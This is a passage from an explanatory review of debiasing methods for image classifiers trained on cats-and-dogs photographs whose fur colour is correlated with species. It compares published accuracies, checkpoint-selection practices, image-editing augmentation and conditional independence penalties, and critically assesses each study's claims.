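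| Kim and colleagues, no gradient reversal | 88.53 | 95.94 | 86.30 | 92.98 |
| Kim and colleagues, full method | 90.29 | 96.38 | 87.26 | 93.76 |

On the reversed sets, the full method scored 90.29% and 87.26%. It made about 61% fewer errors than ordinary training on one set and 62% fewer on the other, with no conflicting images in its training data. The improvement is far too large for noisy labels or chance to explain.

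The evidence for the mutual-information term is weaker. Gradient reversal with the older confusion loss came within about one point of the full method on both reversed sets. Most of the benefit therefore came from training against a colour predictor, and the choice of loss added little.

*Toward Fairness via Maximum Mean Discrepancy Regularization on Logits Space* (2024) found almost no benefit from the method of Kim and colleagues under much milder colour bias. Its training set had up to six times as many black cats as black dogs, with the opposite ratio for white animals. At the strongest bias, ordinary training scored 97.67% and the method scored 97.46%. The method also scored slightly below ordinary training at each of the three weaker levels. It slightly reduced the difference in accuracy between bright and dark animals of the same species, from 3.67 to 3.42 at the strongest bias. A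 good network apparently learns the species without help when one image in seven contradicts the colour rule, so a debiasing method has little to improve.

### The same photographs without pretraining

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) used the sorted photographs for a side experiment in *Network Randomization*, a paper about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. They wanted agents that could still play a video game or move a robot arm when the backgrounds and textures changed. They used the photographs as a quick test of whether their technique made a network ignore surface appearance.

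They trained on the 10,047 images of TB1 and split TB2 into 1,000 validation images and 5,738 test images. They started the ResNet-18 from random weights so that nothing learned from ImageNet could influence the result.

Their technique adds a layer between the image and the network. The layer is a small filter that computes each output value as a weighted sum of neighbouring input values, with weights redrawn at random in every training step. Occasionally the layer passes the image through unchanged, because training only on distorted images can be difficult. Another loss term encourages the network to produce similar features for the distorted and original images.

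The random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so in a given output channel a patch of white fur may have the highest value in one step and the lowest in the next. The technique probably works against a brightness cue because brightness no longer has a stable relationship to the label, while the filter mostly preserves the animal's outline.

Lee and colleagues compared it with standard ways of altering training images. The figures are averages over three runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

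| Treatment of the training images | Accuracy on the training images (%) | Accuracy on reversed test images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 95.0 ± 2.4 | 40.3 ± 1.2 |
| Cutout (random coloured boxes) | 95.9 ± 2.3 | 41.2 ± 1.7 |
| Colour jitter | 95.2 ± 0.6 | 43.5 ± 0.3 |
| Inversion (half of the time) | 91.0 ± 2.0 | 47.1 ± 15.1 |
| Grayscale | 96.4 ± 1.8 | 70.9 ± 1.7 |
| Random layer | 95.9 ± 1.6 | 84.4 ± 4.5 |

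Ordinary training scored 40.3%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the colour cue was misleading the network. Kim and colleagues measured 74.98% with the same training images. The difference probably comes mostly from the pretrained weights, although the training settings differed too.

The weak results for colour jitter make sense if brightness is the cue. Colour jitter multiplies an image's brightness by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5. The cream fur from the earlier example falls from 222 to 111 at the lowest setting, and the brown fur rises from 43 to about 65 at the highest, so the cream fur is still brighter. Cutout covers parts of the picture with coloured boxes and leaves the rest of the fur unchanged.

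Inversion is more puzzling, since it turns light fur dark in half of the cases and should break the link between brightness and species. Its average was 47.1%, but the three runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15.1 points. Perhaps some networks learned to recognise a negative image and reverse the colour rule for it.

Grayscale conversion raised the score by about 31 points here, compared with 9 points for Kim and colleagues' pretrained network on the same pattern. This suggests a network starting from random weights relies much more on hue than a pretrained one.

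Lee and colleagues compare their 84.4% with the 90.3% of Kim and colleagues, and point out that their own method used neither pretrained weights nor information about the bias. The claim about bias information needs qualifying in two ways. Lee and colleagues say that Kim and colleagues used the labels "dark" and "bright", but the colour predictor learned from pixel values. Lee and colleagues' own experiment also used information about the bias, through the validation images.

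Those 1,000 images were all dark dogs and bright cats, like the test images. Lee and colleagues used them to choose between two learning rates and two batch sizes (the number of images processed per step), so they picked the settings that worked best when the colour rule was reversed. A developer who had only the biased photographs could not do this, and one who had 1,000 conflicting images could also add them to the training set. The 84.4% is best read as what the random layer can reach with well-chosen settings. The comparison between the rows of the table is fairer, because every method had the same advantage. Even with it, ordinary training got most of the reversed animals wrong.

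## Training sets with 1% or 5% exceptions, and the 2026 re-test

Kim and colleagues trained their networks without any dark dogs or bright cats. Later researchers usually add a few, which gives a debiasing method some exceptions to find. Several later papers use training sets from *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* by Lee and colleagues, a different group from the one that introduced the random layer.

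### The rebuilt dataset

Kaggle withheld the labels of its test photographs, so Kim and colleagues had relied on another network's predictions instead. Lee and colleagues used only the labelled photographs, which they split into training, validation and test images.

| Name of the training set | Aligned images | Conflicting images | Actual conflict ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8,037 | 80 | 0.99% |
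| 5% | 8,037 | 452 | 5.3% |

The aligned images are bright dogs and dark cats. There are four fifths as many as the 10,047 that Kim and colleagues counted, so the new dataset probably reuses the old sorting, with a fifth of the images held out.

The test set that Lee and colleagues call "unbiased" contains only dark dogs and bright cats, so a colour-only classifier would score 0% on it.

They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights for 50,000 steps. They recorded each run's best accuracy on the conflicting test images and averaged the results over five runs.

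### Learning from a biased network's failures

The most widely copied approach to this dataset is Nam and colleagues' Learning from Failure. It needs no colour labels, but assumes that a network learns the misleading cue first because it is easier to learn than the intended feature. *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* supports this assumption for cats and dogs with 5% exceptions. In ordinary training, the network spent roughly the first 90 of 500 passes through the data learning the shortcut before it began learning the exceptions.

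The method trains two networks side by side. The developer wants the first to be as biased as possible and uses its mistakes to decide which images the second should focus on.

To make the first network biased, Nam and colleagues replace the usual loss with generalised cross-entropy. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, ordinary cross-entropy is −ln p, and the generalised version is

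GCE = (1 − p^q) / q

where q is a number between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the formula becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For larger q, the correction that each image makes to the network is the ordinary correction multiplied by p^q.

Suppose q is 0.7 and the network gives a bright dog a 90% chance of being a dog, but a dark dog only 10%. With ordinary cross-entropy, an image's gradient at the output is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability given to the correct class, so the dark dog's gradient is nine times as large. Generalised cross-entropy multiplies each gradient by p^q, which is 0.93 for the bright dog and 0.20 for the dark one, so the dark dog's gradient is only about twice as large. At a conflict ratio of 1%, there are about 100 aligned images for every exception, so the exceptions have little influence and the network learns to classify by colour.

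The second network trains with ordinary cross-entropy, but each image x has a weight:

w(x) = L_B(x) / (L_B(x) + L_D(x))

L_B is the image's cross-entropy loss in the biased network, and L_D is its loss in the second, debiased network. Suppose the biased network gives a dark dog a 5% chance of being a dog and the second network gives it 60%. The losses are −ln 0.05 = 3.00 and −ln 0.60 = 0.51, so the weight is 3.00 / (3.00 + 0.51), or 0.85. For a bright dog with probabilities of 99% and 90%, the losses are 0.010 and 0.105, and the weight is 0.09. If every exception had the first weight and every other image had the second, the 80 exceptions would carry about 9% of the total training weight instead of 1%.

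### Five quick models that vote

The weights are useful only if the first network is strongly biased. If it has partly learned the exceptions and gives the dark dog a 70% chance of being a dog, its loss falls to 0.36 and the weight drops from 0.85 to 0.41.

Lee and colleagues found that this happens in practice. On cats and dogs at 1%, the biased network in Learning from Failure classified 36.3% of the conflicting test images correctly. The researchers then trained the biased network with ordinary cross-entropy and removed conflicting images from its training data, while the second network still trained on everything. When the biased network saw all 80 conflicting images, the second network scored 53.10% on conflicting test images. When the biased network saw only a fifth of them, the second network scored 79.22%. Removing four fifths of the aligned images as well undid most of that gain,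 and the score fell to 60.78%.

A developer without colour labels can't remove the exceptions by hand, so Lee and colleagues designed a filter called BiasEnsemble:

1. Train five networks with generalised cross-entropy, each from different random weights, for only 1,000 steps.
2. Let each network accept an image if it gives the correct label a probability of at least 99%.
3. Keep the images that at least three of the five networks accept.
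4. Train the biased network on the kept images only. Train the second network on all the images, with weights calculated as before.

The filter uses five networks because a bias can involve several visual features, and networks with different starting weights tend to pick up different ones. On cats and dogs with 1% exceptions, the filter kept 88.6% of the aligned images and 9.5% of the conflicting ones, or about 8 of the 80. The biased network's accuracy on conflicting test images fell from 36.3% to 13.42%. With one filtering network instead of five, the final accuracy was lower (76.98% against 81.52%) and varied more between runs (a standard deviation of 6.63 points against 1.13).

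A stricter filter kept only 1% of the exceptions but also only 58% of the aligned images, and the final accuracy was 76.86%. Lee and colleagues say this filter discards an image only if all five networks reject it. That rule would discard fewer images than a majority vote, so judging by the counts, the filter appears to have kept an image only if all five networks accepted it.

### Accuracy on the exceptions

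The table gives accuracy on the conflicting test images, in percent, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Method | 1% training set | 5% training set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 48.06 ± 7.09 | 69.88 ± 1.73 |
| Kim and colleagues | 50.90 ± 4.62 | 73.96 ± 1.86 |
| Learning from Failure | 71.72 ± 4.56 | 84.32 ± 1.87 |
| Learning from Failure with BiasEnsemble | 81.52 ± 1.13 | 88.60 ± 1.79 |

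Increasing the number of exceptions from 80 to 452 raised the accuracy of ordinary training by almost 22 points, about as much as Learning from Failure did with the original 80.

Kim and colleagues' method gained only 3 points with 1% exceptions, well within the variation between runs. It had gained 15 points on the reversed set in their own experiments with bright dogs and dark cats, but they started from pretrained weights and the networks here did not. Lee and colleagues also list it as a method that uses bias labels. If Lee and colleagues replaced its pixel colours with one bright-or-dark label per image, the colour and species labels would agree on 99% of the training images, which is close to the case that Park and colleagues called almost unsolvable.

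Two papers from 2024 reported higher scores. *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* introduced ETF-Debias, which supplies the colour so that the network doesn't have to learn it. Before training, the researchers assign each bias attribute a fixed list of numbers, choosing lists that are as far apart as possible. For two colours, the lists point in exactly opposite directions. During training, they attach each image's list to the features the network computes from the picture, and an additional loss term encourages the classifier to read the colour from the list. Bright dogs then have less effect on the learned features than dark dogs do, because the classifier can already get bright dogs right from the list. At test time, zeros replace the list, so the classifier must rely on the features from the picture.

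ETF-Debias scored 80.07% with 1% exceptions in the training set and 92.18% with 5%. In the same experiments, Learning from Failure with BiasEnsemble scored 78.87% and 88.60%. The 1.20-point difference at 1% is half the standard deviation of the BiasEnsemble result, which is 2.40 points. ETF-Debias also needs colour labels for every training animal, while BiasEnsemble doesn't.

Dwivedi, Kumari and Kurmi (2024), in *CosFairNet*, reported 93.00% and 96.50%. They also trained a biased and a debiased network, but constrained the weights themselves. The early layers of the debiased network should resemble those of the biased one, because simple features such as edges and colours are useful to both. The later layers, which turn features into a decision, should differ.

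The comparison in Dwivedi and colleagues' paper is misleading. Their network started from pretrained weights, while the scores they list for other methods are identical to those of Lee and colleagues, whose networks started from random weights. In the experiments on the original dataset, ordinary training scored about 75% on reversed animals with pretraining and 40% without, so pretraining could account for much of the lead. With 1% exceptions, Dwivedi and colleagues tried seven strengths for the constraint on the later layers, from 0.1 down to 0.00000001. All scored between 89.20% and 93.00%, and the weakest scored best. This is consistent with something other than the constraint producing most of the gain, but their cats and dogs results don't include a pretrained network with ordinary training, which would have shown whether it did.

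### What changed when aligned accuracy came in

All these scores are for the exceptions. Seo and colleagues objected that earlier researchers chose checkpoints by accuracy on a test set of only conflicting images, and did not report accuracy on aligned images for cats and dogs. A developer with a biased dataset has no such test set for choosing checkpoints, and would want a classifier that also recognises aligned images, such as bright dogs.

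They therefore re-ran ordinary training and seven debiasing methods three times each, starting a ResNet-18 from random weights each time. They set aside a random 20% of the training data for validation and reported both kinds of accuracy for the checkpoint that did best on that 20%. For comparison, they also reported results for the checkpoint that did best on the conflicting test images.

SelecMix (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2022), one of the seven methods, makes extra training images by blending pairs of existing ones that appear to contradict the cue, such as a cat and a dog with similar fur. Another, SoftCon, is a contrastive method, which trains a network to produce similar features for images that belong together.

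These are the results at a conflict ratio of 0%, in percent:

| Method | Conflicting, picked on validation images | Aligned, picked on validation images | Conflicting, picked on conflicting test images | Aligned, picked on conflicting test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20.03 | 97.32 | 25.83 | 93.51 |
| SoftCon | 23.63 | 97.81 | 33.06 | 85.68 |
| Learning from Failure | 30.35 | 83.45 | 54.43 | 59.75 |
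| Learning from Failure with BiasEnsemble | 40.12 | 71.62 | 74.91 | 39.00 |
| SelecMix | 32.38 | 72.30 | 80.98 | 29.03 |

The network trained with SelecMix got only 29.03% of the aligned images right, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It must therefore be responding to colour in the wrong direction, calling many bright animals cats and many dark animals dogs. SelecMix looks very successful under the old rule because the same network got 80.98% of the conflicting images right, against 25.83% for ordinary training.

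The simple model used earlier, in which a network decides some images by species, some by colour and guesses the rest, gives a rough estimate of how far the method reversed the colour rule. The two scores fit a network that uses reversed colour on 52% of images, guesses on 38% and recognises the species on 10%. The method has largely replaced one colour rule with its opposite, which classifies every image correctly in a test set of dark dogs and bright cats.

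The choice of checkpoint hides this, because accuracy fluctuates during training. Choosing by conflict accuracy selects the point in training when the network has swung furthest towards the reversed rule. This added about 6 points to the conflict accuracy of ordinary training and 49 points to that of SelecMix, so it favours methods whose networks swing the most.

Dwivedi and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that classifying aligned images is less critical than classifying conflicting ones, and that near-perfect aligned accuracy has little practical value if a network fails on the exceptions. This is a fair reason to pay attention to the exceptions, but not to ignore aligned accuracy. Their supplement describes test sets that invert the training mix, with 99% conflicting images and 1% aligned ones. A classifier with the reversed colour rule would score 99% on such a set.

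### Re-testing with some exceptions present

A conflict ratio of 0% is a difficult setting for these methods. Learning from Failure gives more weight to exceptions, and here there are none. It instead gives the most weight to the aligned images that the biased network classifies worst, perhaps a bright dog photographed in shadow or a dark cat lit by a flash. These images could even teach the second network that dark means dog.

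The more relevant results are in the appendix, where Seo and colleagues repeat the comparison with 1% and 5% exceptions. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on conflicting images, then on aligned images.

| Method | 1%, picked on validation images | 1%, picked on conflicting test images | 5%, picked on validation images | 5%, picked on conflicting test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.28 / 96.75 | 37.90 / 93.39 | 56.55 / 96.00 | 59.85 / 95.52 |
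| SoftCon | 32.00 / 97.62 | 41.62 / 90.03 | 69.50 / 97.38 | 73.75 / 96.12 |
| Learning from Failure | 46.10 / 74.58 | 70.75 / 52.05 | 48.28 / 67.70 | 82.10 / 32.82 |
| Learning from Failure with BiasEnsemble | 58.04 / 52.08 | 83.33 / 29.00 | 75.45 / 45.83 | 88.16 / 24.66 |
| SelecMix | 41.05 / 65.40 | 88.18 / 22.77 | 40.38 / 60.25 | 89.40 / 21.51 |

With the old way of picking checkpoints, the re-run closely reproduces the published scores for Learning from Failure and BiasEnsemble. With 1% and 5% exceptions, Learning from Failure scored 70.75% and 82.10%, compared with the published 71.72% and 84.32%. With BiasEnsemble, the scores were 83.33% and 88.16%, compared with 81.52% and 88.60%. Ordinary training scored about ten points lower than in 2022 at both ratios. Lee and colleagues give no aligned accuracy in their comparison of methods, but the close match makes it likely that their networks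 also did badly on bright dogs and dark cats.

Exceptions in the training data did not prevent the reversal. With 5% exceptions, the BiasEnsemble network that got 88.16% of the conflicting images right got only 24.66% of the aligned ones right. The weights may explain why. There are about 18 aligned images for every exception, so if each exception has more than 18 times the weight of an aligned image, the exceptions together outweigh the aligned images. In the earlier example, the ratio was about 10. If the biased network becomes more confident and gives the bright dog a 99.9% chance instead of 99%, the dog's weight drops from 0.09 to 0.009 and the ratio rises to about 90. The 452 exceptions then carry 84% of the total weight, so "dark means dog" is the rule that fits most of the second network's weighted training data.

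This explanation is an inference from the formula, since Seo and colleagues don't report the weights. If it is right, a more biased first network or more exceptions can make Learning from Failure perform worse. The averages of the two accuracies are consistent with this. With checkpoints picked on validation images, ordinary training improved from 62.01% with 1% exceptions to 76.28% with 5%, while Learning from Failure fell from 60.34% to 57.99%.

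### Editing the photographs

Seo and colleagues propose adding the missing images. Their method, BiasEdit, starts with the search described earlier for a misleading keyword. On cats and dogs, it selected "black" for cats and "brown" for dogs at all three conflict ratios. The next keywords for dogs were "leash" and "grass", which shows that the dogs and cats in these photographs also differ in their surroundings.

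A pretrained image editor that follows written instructions then makes two new versions of each training photograph. One changes the misleading attribute and keeps the species, and the other changes the species and keeps the rest of the picture. For faces, where the label is age and the cue is gender, an instruction might be to turn a young woman into a young man, or into an old woman. For a light-coloured dog, the new versions would be a dark dog and a light-coloured cat. Both new pictures are conflicting images, and adding them to the originals triples the size of the training set. A network then trains on this set in the ordinary way.

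At a conflict ratio of 0%, BiasEdit scored 59.04% on conflicting images and 96.91% on aligned ones, with the checkpoint chosen on validation images. The gap was 38 points, compared with 77 for ordinary training, so the network relied on colour about half as much. At 1% the scores were 63.04% and 97.08%, and at 5% they were 77.70% and 97.16%.

Further experiments at 0% examined where the gain comes from. The figures are averages of conflicting and aligned accuracy.

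| Training data | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original photographs only | 58.67 |
| Plus pictures with the species changed | 68.97 |
| Plus pictures with the misleading attribute changed | 73.38 |
| Plus both kinds | 77.98 |
| Both kinds, cut to the size of the original dataset | 73.10 |
| Plus pictures generated from written descriptions | 61.79 |

The fifth row shows that most of the gain doesn't come from having more pictures, since generating new ones from captions helped little. Seo and colleagues attribute this to details such as pose and camera angle, which captions rarely capture and image editing mostly preserves.

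### How far to trust the re-test

The 2026 re-test comes from researchers with their own method to promote, so its comparison deserves the same scrutiny as the ones they criticise.

BiasEdit uses much more information than the methods it is compared with. When every bright animal in the training set is a dog, nothing in that set can show that colour is irrelevant, so the information has to come from elsewhere. BiasEdit gets it from a vision-language model and an image editor, both trained on huge collections of pictures, which can already depict a black dog. The other methods start from random weights and see only the biased photographs. The result shows that outside knowledge is very useful here, but it is weaker evidence about which method makes the best use of the same data.

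The validation images may also give BiasEdit an advantage. For other methods, they are as biased as the training images. At a conflict ratio of 1%, only about 16 of some 1,600 would be exceptions, so they would hardly affect which checkpoint is chosen. Seo and colleagues note that a less biased validation set would be better for choosing a model, and that their edited pictures make it possible to build one. If their own 20% validation split came from the edited collection, BiasEdit's checkpoint was chosen with a better validation set. This would be legitimate, since a developer could do the same, but part of BiasEdit's lead could come from checkpoint selection rather than training.

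Some of the baseline results also look suspiciously poor. With 5% exceptions, the best validation checkpoint of Learning from Failure with BiasEnsemble scored 45.83% on aligned images and 75.45% on conflicting ones. Since about 95% of the validation images are aligned, its validation accuracy would have been roughly 47%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Either no saved checkpoint was better than guessing, or something in the settings did not suit the method. Seo and colleagues used identical settings for every method and don't report the variation between runs in their comparison tables.

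Both ways of picking checkpoints are also extreme, since one uses only the exceptions and the other uses almost none. Neither would find a checkpoint that does fairly well on both the exceptions and the other images. Reweighting methods might do better if a developer had a small balanced validation set, although the developer would have to know about the bias to collect one.

The main criticism holds despite these doubts. It rests on the aligned accuracy of networks selected the way earlier papers selected theirs. For Learning from Failure, with and without BiasEnsemble, those networks came within about two points of the published conflict scores. A high score on a test set of only dark dogs and bright cats doesn't show that a network has learned to tell the species apart. The case for BiasEdit over the alternatives is weaker. SoftCon, which doesn't edit images, averaged 83.44% with 5% exceptions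 and checkpoints selected on validation images, compared with 87.43% for BiasEdit and 76.28% for ordinary training.

### Whether real data look like this

*Towards Real World Debiasing* (2024) makes the broader objection that benchmarks with deliberately severe bias poorly represent the biases in real datasets. It distinguishes how strongly a cue is tied to a label from how much of the data the cue affects, and a benchmark can be unrealistic in either respect.

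The natural colour bias in the cats and dogs photographs is much weaker than the planted one and affects fewer pictures. In the training sets of Lee and colleagues, about 95% or 99% of the animals have the expected colour, and if they reused the earlier sorting, every animal is clearly bright or dark. In the collection Kaggle released, a third of the animals fit neither group, and the rule "bright means dog" is right for only about 60% of the rest.

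An extremely biased training set is still a good way to test whether a network can come to rely on a cue, but it is a poorer guide to which remedy to use on ordinary data. Under milder colour bias, the method of Kim and colleagues was no more accurate than ordinary training. In the re-test, which used validation images to pick checkpoints, Learning from Failure beat ordinary training on conflicting images with 1% exceptions, but with 5% exceptions ordinary training did better on both conflicting and aligned images. A developer whose data contain many exceptions could therefore lose accuracy by choosing a method for its score at 1%.

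## Changing the colour correlation in steps, and recolouring single animals

Most of the experiments described so far used a conflict ratio of 0%, 1% or 5% and judged networks by their average accuracy. A research group in Jena, Germany, varied the conflict ratio over its whole range in one study, and in another changed the fur colour of individual animals and tracked the network's answer.

### Eleven training sets

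Reimers and colleagues started from the sorted animals and set aside a fifth of each of the four kinds for testing. They built eleven training sets from the rest. In the first, every dog is light and every cat is dark. The share of dogs that are dark and the share of cats that are light each rise by ten percentage points from one set to the next, until all the dogs are dark and all the cats are light. Colour and species are independent in the sixth set. The correlation then reverses, so a set with 90% dark dogs is as biased as one with 10%.

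All the sets have 2,469 images, so the amount of data can't explain differences between them. The network was a ResNet-18 that started from random weights instead of ImageNet weights, because ImageNet already contains thousands of dogs. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. The last two columns show results with a debiasing penalty that either ignores the species label (unconditional) or takes it into account (conditional).

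| Dark dogs and light cats | Ordinary training | Best of three older debiasing methods | Unconditional penalty | Conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.7 | 61.7 | 61.1 | 61.5 |
| 10% | 80.0 | 78.5 | 75.9 | 80.1 |
| 20% | 84.5 | 82.9 | 81.6 | 85.5 |
| 30% | 85.2 | 84.2 | 83.4 | 86.3 |
| 40% | 85.9 | 87.0 | 86.1 | 87.5 |
| 50% | 85.9 | 86.6 | 86.3 | 86.0 |
| 60% | 86.6 | 86.0 | 84.4 | 85.6 |
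| 70% | 84.4 | 85.4 | 83.5 | 85.9 |
| 80% | 82.9 | 82.6 | 82.0 | 83.6 |
| 90% | 77.3 | 75.8 | 75.7 | 79.1 |
| 100% | 61.2 | 61.2 | 60.6 | 61.6 |

With ordinary training, the first 10% of exceptions, about 250 photographs, raise accuracy by 17.3 points. The next 10% add 4.5 points, and going from 20% to 50% adds only 1.4. Past 50%, the curve is nearly a mirror image, staying almost flat and then falling steeply.

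Accuracy recovers well before colour stops being a useful shortcut. With 10% exceptions, colour still gives 0.53 bits of information about species, and a colour-only classifier would get 90% of the training images right, but the network has already regained three quarters of the accuracy it lost. The popular training sets with 0%, 1% and 5% exceptions are all in the range where accuracy rises fastest as exceptions are added, so a few dozen photographs can matter more than the choice of method.

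The conditional penalty had the highest score in the table, 87.5% at 40% dark dogs, where ordinary training scored 85.9%. It scored 86.0% at 50%, where colour is useless as a cue, and the theory gives no reason to expect a better score at 40%. With only three runs per cell, the middle of the table is best read as a plateau at around 86%.

If the test set was literally a fifth of each kind of animal, it had the same mix as the whole collection, in which the rule "bright means dog" is right about 60% of the time. A classifier using only colour would then score about 60% after training on the first set and 40% after training on the last. But ordinary training gave almost the same score with either set. Either the researchers balanced the test set, or the two networks differed in how much they had learned besides colour.

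### Why a perfect classifier fails the usual test

Many debiasing methods, including the one by Kim and colleagues, try to make a network's features independent of the bias attribute. Reimers and colleagues argue that this is the wrong goal, because a perfect classifier would not meet it.

If a training set has 1,000 dogs, 900 of them light, and 1,000 cats, 900 of them dark, a classifier that makes no mistakes will call 90% of the light animals dogs but only 10% of the dark ones. Its answers correlate with colour even if it never uses colour, because species and colour are correlated in this set.

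To make its answers independent of colour, the classifier would have to label the same share of light and dark animals as dogs. If that share were 50%, it would get at least 400 of the 1,000 light animals wrong, and at least 400 of the dark ones. Any other share between 10% and 90% gives the same minimum total, so its training accuracy could not exceed 60%. In general, the ceiling is 50% plus the conflict ratio, so at a conflict ratio of 0% the classifier could do no better than random guessing. But the penalty is only one part of the training objective, so a network settles on a compromise between accuracy and independence from colour.

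Reimers and colleagues prove the point for a simple linear model. The image contains a signal S, which determines the label L = ζS, and a bias variable B = αS + βN, where N is noise unrelated to S. In a biased training set α is not zero. A perfect classifier recovers S and outputs ζS, so the covariance between its output and the bias is

ζ · α · variance(S)

This covariance is zero only if the dataset is unbiased, every image has the same signal, or the label doesn't depend on the signal. Penalising it therefore pushes ζ, the link between the signal and the network's output, towards zero.

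Their alternative is to require independence only within each class. Among the dogs, and likewise among the cats, the network's features should not depend on whether the fur is light or dark. A perfect classifier meets this requirement because it labels all the dogs correctly, whatever their colour. A colour-only classifier fails because it labels 100% of the light dogs as dogs but 0% of the dark ones. In the linear model, the perfect classifier's output is identical to the label, so it is constant within each class and cannot correlate with colour there.

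They turned this into a penalty for the cats and dogs using a version of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion that is conditional on the label. The criterion measures, roughly, whether images with similar features also tend to have similar colours. The unconditional penalty in the table leaves out the label.

However, if every dog in the training set is light, there are no dark dogs to compare with the light ones. The colour-only classifier then satisfies the requirement as well as the perfect one, so the penalty cannot favour either.

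### What the penalty gained

The results fit the argument quite well. The unconditional penalty did worse than ordinary training in seven of the eight sets with partial bias, including by 4.1 points at 10% dark dogs. The conditional penalty beat the unconditional one in all eight. At 0% and 100%, where its requirement imposes no constraint, the conditional penalty was within about a point of ordinary training.

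Reimers and colleagues report a correlation of 0.858 between the strength of the bias and the advantage of the conditional over the unconditional penalty. The published scores give about that figure only if one leaves out the two ends of the range of colour correlations. Including them lowers it to roughly 0.28, as expected if the conditional penalty has no information to use there.

The gain over ordinary training is much smaller, and far below the gain from the first 250 exceptions. It averages 0.9 points over the eight partly biased sets, and at 60% dark dogs ordinary training was better.

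The penalty also failed to achieve its aim. Reimers and colleagues tested statistically whether the finished networks' answers still depended on colour. When the exceptions made up 10% or 20% of the images, on either side of the peak, two different tests found a dependence in every run of every method, including the conditional method.

One possible reason is that a network trains on small batches of images, and each batch gives only a rough estimate of the dependence. If a batch has 30 dogs and 10% of dogs are dark, the comparison within the class rests on about three dark dogs. Reimers and colleagues acknowledge in *Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (2021), the published version of the study, that small samples disturb conditional tests more than unconditional ones.

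### Why Kim and colleagues succeeded anyway

The method of Kim and colleagues scored 90.29% on dark dogs and bright cats after training on TB1, which contains only bright dogs and dark cats. It should have failed if removing colour information also removed information about species.

Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, give the general form of the problem. Let Z be the network's features, Y the label and A the bias attribute. Then

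I(Z; Y) ≤ I(Z; A) + H(Y | A)

The left side is the information the features contain about the label. The right side is the information they contain about the bias attribute, plus the uncertainty about the label that remains once the attribute is known. At a conflict ratio of 0% that uncertainty is zero, so features with no information about colour have none about species. At 1%, such features can have at most 0.08 bits of information about species.

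The inequality holds because the features carry at least as much information about the label and attribute together as about the label alone. This joint information is the sum of I(Z; A) and the information the features add about the label once the attribute is known, which can't exceed the uncertainty H(Y | A).

Li and colleagues tested six debiasing methods on face photographs in which sex perfectly predicted whether a person had blond hair. Ordinary training scored 33.89% on conflicting images, and Kim and colleagues' method scored 29.72%. None of the six clearly beat ordinary training, and the researchers estimated that the features kept almost all their information about sex.

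Under the bound, the network could have succeeded on TB1 only if it kept some colour information. The dog images in TB1 are exactly the bright images, so features that can be used to identify the dogs in the training set can also be used to identify the bright images. Kim and colleagues' explanation, that the colour predictor failed because the colour was gone, therefore can't be the full explanation.

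Part of the explanation may be the pixel labels, which, unlike a single bright-or-dark label, vary within each species. Reimers and colleagues showed in a small synthetic experiment that such variation can matter. Every training cross was green and every square violet, but the researchers added noise to the colours and recorded each image's average colour as a number. Their conditional penalties still scored 84.0% to 85.4%, against 81.9% for ordinary training and 77.1% for the method of Kim and colleagues. All the networks started from random weights, and the researchers chose the settings on unbiased validation images.

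Pretraining is probably the more important explanation. In *SABAF*, an extension of their earlier paper, Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023) prove that a method can fully remove a perfectly predictive attribute without losing accuracy only if there is a wider distribution in which the attribute does not perfectly predict the label. ImageNet contains dogs of many colours, so pretraining on it gives a network some access to such a distribution. This fits the earlier comparisons, in which ordinary training did far better on animals with reversed colours when it used pretrained weights, and the method of Kim and colleagues gained little without them.

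None of these experiments varied the pretraining and the type of colour label separately, so we don't know how much each contributed to the result. The sweep can't settle this either, because Reimers and colleagues left Kim and colleagues' method out of their cats and dogs comparison.

### Networks for the recolouring test

Low accuracy on dark dogs could have causes other than their darkness, so a more direct test is to change the colour of one animal and keep everything else the same. Penzel and Denzler (2025) did this with an image editor in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*. Denzler also co-authored the sweep.

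To get biased networks, they first asked LLaVA, a vision-language model, whether the animal in each photograph had dark fur, treated "no" as light fur, and checked the results by hand. This gave them three training sets: the full set of 8,005 images, the 3,881 images of dark cats and light dogs, and the 4,124 images of light cats and dark dogs.

By LLaVA's labels, colour and species are almost independent in the full set. Kim and colleagues found a 60 to 40 split, but only among animals that were clearly bright or dark. LLaVA had to put every animal, including spotted and striped ones, into one of two groups.

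Penzel and Denzler trained a ConvMixer, a fairly simple convolutional network, on each of the three sets. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training set | All test animals | Dark cats and light dogs | Light cats and dark dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 90.71 | 92.52 | 89.22 |
| Dark cats and light dogs | 69.40 | 93.92 | 45.78 |
| Light cats and dark dogs | 70.93 | 48.45 | 92.75 |

The biased networks lost 48 and 44 points when the colours were reversed, while the unbiased network stayed near 90% on both kinds of image. In the simple model used earlier, gaps of this size mean colour decides a little under half of the answers. The unbiased network trained on about twice as many images, which may explain some of its lead on the full test set, but not the size of these gaps.

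Scores of 46% and 48% on reversed colours are well above the 20% that Seo and colleagues measured for ordinary training at a conflict ratio of 0%. The looser colour labels may explain part of the difference. A brown tabby that LLaVA labels light contradicts the colour rule about as much as it supports it, so these training sets probably contain some weak exceptions.

### Darkening one dog

The image editor takes a photograph and a written instruction, here to change the fur colour to black. It builds the new picture by removing noise in many small steps. At each step it estimates the noise e twice, with and without the instruction, and combines the two:

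e(without) + s · (e(with) − e(without))

The *guidance scale* s sets how strongly the instruction affects the picture. Penzel and Denzler raised it from 1.05 to 14.7 in steps of 0.15, producing 92 versions of the same photograph in which the fur changes from light to black. They gave every version to the three networks and recorded the probability of "cat".

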